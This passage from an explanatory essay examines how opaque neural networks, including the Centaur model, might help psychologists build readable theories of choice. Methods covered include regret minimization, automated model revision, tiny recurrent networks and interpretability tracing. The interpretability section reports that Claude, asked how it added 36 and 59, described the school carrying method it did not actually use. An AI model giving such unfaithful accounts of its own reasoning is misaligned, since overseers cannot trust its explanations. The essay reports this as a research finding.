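Sullivan then compares three trained networks that she considers equally opaque. One checks photographs of moles for melanoma, and its makers say it outperforms dermatologists. Doctors already know a lot about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so Sullivan thinks the network can help them understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy. Another network, called deep patient, predicts dozens of illnesses from medical records. It predicted uncomplicated diabetes poorly, and its makers suspected that this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups. The network may therefore be tracking doctors' decisions to order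 tests as well as the illnesses.

The link is weakest for a network that predicts people's sexual orientation from photographs on dating websites. Given five photographs each of a gay man and a straight man, it correctly identified which man was gay 91 per cent of the time (83 per cent for women). Its makers took this as support for a theory that hormones in the womb influence sexual orientation. But they noted that the network relied partly on grooming and on how people pose for dating profiles, which have nothing to do with those hormones.

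Sullivan's critics agree that links matter, but deny that scientists can therefore ignore what happens inside a network. Her three networks are equally opaque, so comparing them cannot show whether opacity matters too. The critics also think Schelling's board is a poor comparison. He chose its rule and could state it in a sentence, whereas nobody chose the rule that a trained network follows. Nobody can find that rule by listing the network's output for every input either, because even black-and-white pictures of only 28 by 28 dots allow 2^784 possible inputs, or about 10^236.

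The critics seem to be right about cases where a network has picked up something new. Suppose the melanoma network flags a mole that every dermatologist would call harmless, and a biopsy finds cancer. Doctors' existing knowledge of moles won't explain why this one was dangerous. They could reduce the link uncertainty with more research, but only if they knew what to look for. Schelling's readers knew to ask people about their neighbours because his rule was about neighbours.

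Sullivan has since accepted part of this. In *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, she says that a model's inner workings can pose a problem of their own, and that scientists need more transparency when being wrong would do more harm. Sullivan and Jensen (2026) also disagree about what sort of model a network is. Sullivan's *Do ML models represent their targets?* compares networks used in science to highly idealised toy models like Schelling's, while Jensen's *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* treats them as phenomenological models, which describe a pattern without explaining what produces it. If Jensen's comparison is better, evidence for the link might confirm only that the pattern is real, and the pattern would still need an explanation.

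### Learning from avoidable mistakes

Psychologists can sometimes find out what to look for without opening the network. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, propose the following method:

1. Collect a very large number of people's choices.
2. Train an opaque network to predict them.
3. Fit a simple model that people can read to the same choices.
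4. Find the cases where the two models' predictions differ most.
5. Look for something that these cases have in common, and add it to the readable model.
6. Repeat until the two models predict about equally well, then test the additions in new experiments.

"Regret" here refers to mistakes that the readable model could have avoided. Suppose a person chooses A, and the readable model had given A a probability of only 0.2. Whether this matters depends on what the opaque model predicted. The last column of the table shows how much worse the readable model scored, using the same logarithmic scoring as the tests of Centaur. (The probabilities are invented.)

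| Opaque model's probability for A | What the miss suggests | Difference in score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | The readable model is missing something predictable | 1.50 |
| 0.5 | Much of the miss is noise, though 0.2 was probably too low | 0.92 |
| 0.2 | Nobody could have seen this choice coming, as far as we can tell | 0 |

If researchers compare the readable model directly with what people did, the largest gaps they find will often be due to chance. Suppose 60 per cent of people would choose A in some situation and the readable model predicts 50 per cent, an error of 0.1. If only 25 people have faced the situation, the share who chose A will typically differ from 60 per cent by about 0.1 as well. On average, the squared gap between the model and the data is then about 0.02, of which 0.1² comes from the model's error and 0.0096, or about half, comes from chance.

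Suppose the network's estimate is typically off by 0.03, and its errors are unrelated to those of the readable model. The squared gap between the two models then averages 0.1² + 0.03², or about 0.011, nearly all of which comes from the readable model's error. So the network is a better guide to that error than the data, as long as it has been trained on enough choices for its own errors to be smaller than the noise in the data. But if both models wrongly predict 50 per cent, comparing them won't reveal the error.

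Agrawal and colleagues tried the method on about 15 million decisions from the Moral Machine, a website that asks people whom a driverless car should kill when it cannot save everyone. Their readable model added up a value for each person or animal on each side, with penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally. It had 22 adjustable settings, compared with over 3,000 in the network.

The largest gap between the readable model and the data came from a dilemma in which more than 99 per cent of 649 people let the car kill four humans to save a dog and three cats. The readable model predicted 12 per cent, and the network 17 per cent. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11 and 26 per cent of people chose to kill the humans. Agrawal and colleagues treat the result as noise. A fault in the data seems more likely, because chance could hardly produce such a result with 649 people, but in either case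 psychologists would have no effect to explain.

The largest gaps between the two *models* were more useful. Many involved a person crossing illegally in front of the car and an animal crossing legally in the other lane. In one dilemma, the readable model predicted that 70 per cent of people would let the car hit the person, the network predicted 27 per cent, and the true figure was 30 per cent. The readable model had summed the penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally, and the total outweighed the difference in value between a person and an animal. Agrawal and colleagues therefore added a principle that humans come before animals. The new model made errors when the human was a criminal, so they added an exception.

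Over four rounds, the readable model's accuracy in predicting decisions rose from 75.6 to 76.8 per cent, matching the network's. Agrawal and colleagues then ran new experiments. In one, when a dog was on the other side, participants saved criminals less often than homeless, old or ordinary men in all 18 comparisons. In another, the researchers tested whether people are more forgiving of children who cross illegally alone than of children who do so with an adult. They predicted a difference in four comparisons and no difference in eight others, and were right about three of the four and seven of the eight.

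These experiments did not involve the network at all. It had only shown the researchers where to look.

### Choosing between two products

Most psychology experiments are far too small to train a network of their own. Centaur had already learned from 160 experiments, so Binz and colleagues used it as the opaque model for a study with fewer than 100 participants. In each round, four experts either approved or did not approve each of two products, and the participant had to say which product was better. The participants knew how reliable each expert was. In one round the ratings were:

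| | Expert 1 (90% reliable) | Expert 2 (80%) | Expert 3 (70%) | Expert 4 (60%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Product A | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Product B | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The original study considered three strategies. A person who counts approvals chooses B, by three to two. One who weights each approval by the expert's reliability also chooses B, by 2.1 to 1.5. A person who "takes the best" follows the most reliable expert who approves only one of the products, and so chooses A.

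The researchers gave transcripts of the experiment to DeepSeek-R1, a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, and asked it to explain each participant's strategy in under 200 words. In one answer, it described a participant who counted approvals and followed the most reliable expert only to break a tie. As far as the researchers knew, nobody had combined the two strategies in this way. They turned the answer into equations, which fitted people's choices better than any of the three original strategies.

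They measured fit with the Akaike information criterion, or AIC. Lower scores are better, and each adjustable setting adds 2 to a model's score to discourage needless complexity. DeepSeek-R1's rule scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5, so people were evidently doing something predictable that the rule left out.

Binz and colleagues examined the ten choices where Centaur had the greatest advantage and noticed that people sometimes followed a more reliable expert even when the other product had more approvals. In the round shown above, for example, the participant chose A, but the rule predicts B. The researchers therefore replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies, in which one setting determines how much a person relies on the best experts. The new model scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur.

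Anyone can work out what this model predicts. Counting gives every expert a weight of 1, and the researchers' version of taking the best gives them weights of 1, ½, ¼ and ⅛. Someone who relies 90 per cent on taking the best and 10 per cent on counting therefore gives the experts weights of about 1.00, 0.55, 0.33 and 0.21. She will tend to follow the best expert when the next two disagree (1.00 against 0.88), but not when all three others disagree (1.00 against 1.09).

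The model's scores are weaker evidence for it than they appear. Binz and colleagues revised the model after looking at some of the choices they later used to score it. They also fitted its settings to each person's whole session, whereas Centaur predicted each choice using only the earlier ones. AIC's penalty for extra settings is meant to correct for this second advantage, but testing the model on new participants would be better.

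The doubts about Centaur matter less here than they did when it was a candidate theory. The final model is a claim about how people weigh experts' opinions, so it has to be faithful to those people rather than to Centaur. It could still be right even if Centaur predicted these choices through a process unlike any in the human mind, perhaps by picking up each person's habits.

Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025), in *Automated scientific minimization of regret*, tried to remove the human researcher from the process. Their program finds the choices that Centaur predicted better than the readable model by at least 0.05 on the logarithmic score. It sends these choices and the readable model's code to a second language model, Qwen3-32B, which rewrites the code. The program then fits the new version and repeats these steps. The researchers ran it ten times from each of the three original strategies,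 with five rounds per run. The final models had an average AIC of 80.7, and the best scored 71.7.

They say the resulting models predict people "at noise ceiling". The noise ceiling is the best score any model could reach, given that people do not always make the same choice in the same situation. If someone repeatedly shown the same two products would choose A 80 per cent of the time, no model could do better than to give A a probability of 0.8, which scores 0.50 per choice on average. But the paper does not estimate this ceiling separately. It shows only that the best of the models did as well as Centaur, which may itself fall short of the ceiling.

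### Networks small enough to follow

A psychologist who wants both accuracy and intelligibility can instead train a network small enough for people to follow. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, did this for six tasks, three with animals and three with people. In a recurrent network, units carry information from one choice to the next, so the network can learn from rewards as an animal does.

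In one task, monkeys chose between two actions. One brought a reward more often, until the two swapped without warning. A network with a single unit summarises everything an animal has learned as one number, its current preference between the actions. This number is the logarithm of the odds of choosing the first action, so an animal that chooses it three times out of four has a preference of ln 3, or about 1.1. After each choice, the preference changes by an amount that depends on its previous value, the action the animal took, and whether it got a reward.

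With two actions and two outcomes, four curves show everything the network does. In a simple textbook model, each curve would be a straight line, meaning that the animal always closes the same fraction of the gap between its present preference and some target. A bent curve means that the animal learns faster at some levels of preference than at others. Ji-An and colleagues report finding such variable learning rates. They also found that an animal's tendency to repeat an action can depend on its current state, which the standard models had missed.

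Networks with two units predicted the monkeys' choices best, while predicting the choices of mice in a harder task required four. In every animal task, these tiny networks predicted choices better than standard models that track the same number of quantities. The researchers also simulated animals whose strategies they had written themselves. The best network had one unit for each quantity the true strategy tracked, which suggests that the method doesn't add unnecessary complexity.

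With human participants, the best networks had between 5 and 20 units. Nobody can draw the behaviour of 20 interacting units as four curves, so it is less clear that people could follow these larger networks. But networks with two to four units still beat the standard models of the same size.

Small networks also need a lot of data, because even a network with one or two units has 40 to 80 weights. They needed between 500 and 3,000 choices from each animal to beat the standard models, but people in experiments like these usually make about 200. The researchers therefore trained a large network on all the participants together, then trained a small one to imitate its probabilities for one individual. This reduced the number of choices needed for one mouse from 3,000 to 350. The large network is opaque, but it improves a small model that people may be able to understand.

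### Looking inside large networks

Interpretability researchers try to describe what the parts of a large network compute. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published in 2025 by a team at Anthropic, traces how one of the company's Claude language models reached some of its answers. The team built a more readable substitute for parts of the network from "features", which are patterns of activity that people can often label.

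When the researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". The trace suggested that Dallas had activated features for Texas, which then led to Austin. But the model could have learned to go straight from Dallas to Austin, since the two names often appear together. To check, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, and the answer changed to Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model had used the state as a step. The researchers said their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small part of what the model was doing.

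This test matters because a clear description of the network can still be wrong. A description is faithful if it correctly describes how the network reaches its answers, not just what they are. The same researchers asked the model to add 36 and 59. Inside the network, one set of features estimated the rough size of the sum while another computed its last digit, 5. But when the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. Anyone can follow that description, and the method gives the right answer for every sum, but the model didn't use it.

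Saliency maps can mislead in the same way. They highlight the parts of an image that most affected a network's answer. Sullivan thinks they show enough about how a network works for us to begin using it to understand things. They can help, for example by revealing that a network tells wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. But in 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues scrambled a network's weights and found that some widely used methods still produced similar maps. Those maps looked convincing, but could not have been showing what the network had learned.

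Intervening on a network works better because it can prove a description wrong. If the answer had still been Austin after the researchers replaced Texas with California, they would have had to give up their description or say what else was involved. A successful test supports the description only in the cases they tried, and only as a description of the network, not of people.

### Two readable models that fit equally well

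A readable account can also match people's choices for the wrong reason. In the product study, the model that Binz and colleagues revised by hand and the best model the program found both scored 71.7, but they describe people differently. The hand-revised model mixes taking the best with counting. The program repeatedly produced models that weight experts' approvals by reliability and give extra weight to the most reliable expert.

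The difference is easy to miss. Suppose a simple version of the second model gives the experts weights of 1.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, where the 1.8 is invented. We can compare it with the person in the earlier example, whose weights were about 1.00, 0.55, 0.33 and 0.21:

| Which experts disagree | Mixture with counting | Extra weight for the best expert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best against the next two | 1.00 to 0.88, follows the best | 1.8 to 1.5, follows the best |
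| Best against the other three | 1.00 to 1.09, follows the three | 1.8 to 2.1, follows the three |
| Second against third and fourth | 0.55 to 0.54, almost even | 0.8 to 1.3, follows the pair |

A psychologist who saw only the first two kinds of disagreement could not tell which model was right. She could find out by showing people more pairs of the third kind. Centaur could help her choose the pairs, but she would need human participants to settle the question. If the two models predicted the same choice for every pair she could think of, she would need other evidence, such as which ratings people looked at first.

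Plaut and Shallice faced a similar problem when they varied their networks to find out which features caused the reading errors. But they were comparing networks they had built themselves, whereas a psychologist looking for readable models can never be sure she has thought of them all. An automated search can propose many more than she would, but this helps only if somebody tests the ones that fit.

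### Behaviour with no short description

All of this assumes that there is a short description to find. Suppose a trainer tosses a coin to decide the correct answer, yes or no, to each of 100 questions, and a network learns all the answers. There are 2^100 possible lists of answers but fewer than 2^90 descriptions shorter than 90 binary digits, so fewer than one list in 1,000 has a description that short. To say what the network does, we would almost certainly have to give nearly the whole list.

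Centaur predicts the behaviour of people who weren't in its training data, so it must have picked up some regularities. But there could be thousands of small ones. English spelling, for example, has hundreds of exceptions like "yacht", and a person could read a list of them without finding a way to summarise it. Agrawal and colleagues may have been approaching this point in their work on the Moral Machine. Their last additions to the readable model combined three features at a time and raised its accuracy only from 76.4 to 76.8 per cent. Each addition makes sense by itself, but a model that needed ten thousand of them would be as hard to follow as Weinberg's tape.

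Failing to find a short description does not show that there isn't one. The digits 1415926535 look random until somebody notices that they come from pi. Mathematicians have proved that no general procedure can find the shortest description of any given data. In the coin-toss case, we can be nearly certain that there is no short description only because we know where the answers came from.

For other networks, researchers could still collect evidence on whether a short description exists by finding the best readable model they can at each of many lengths and testing each one on new choices. If the predictions stopped improving at a short length and matched the full network's, a short description would exist. If they kept improving until the readable model was nearly as large as the network, and other teams using quite different concepts found the same, then a short description probably wouldn't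 exist.

Researchers could also switch off small parts of the network one at a time. The network would be working much like a list if each part affected only a handful of unrelated cases, but there would be a pattern to summarise if a few parts affected thousands of cases.

Ji-An and colleagues have tried something like the first test on people. In their three human tasks, networks with 50 units predicted choices about as well as networks with 5 to 20, so enlarging the network seems to stop improving predictions long before it reaches 70 billion weights. But each person made only 150 to 200 choices, which may be too few to reveal anything more complicated.
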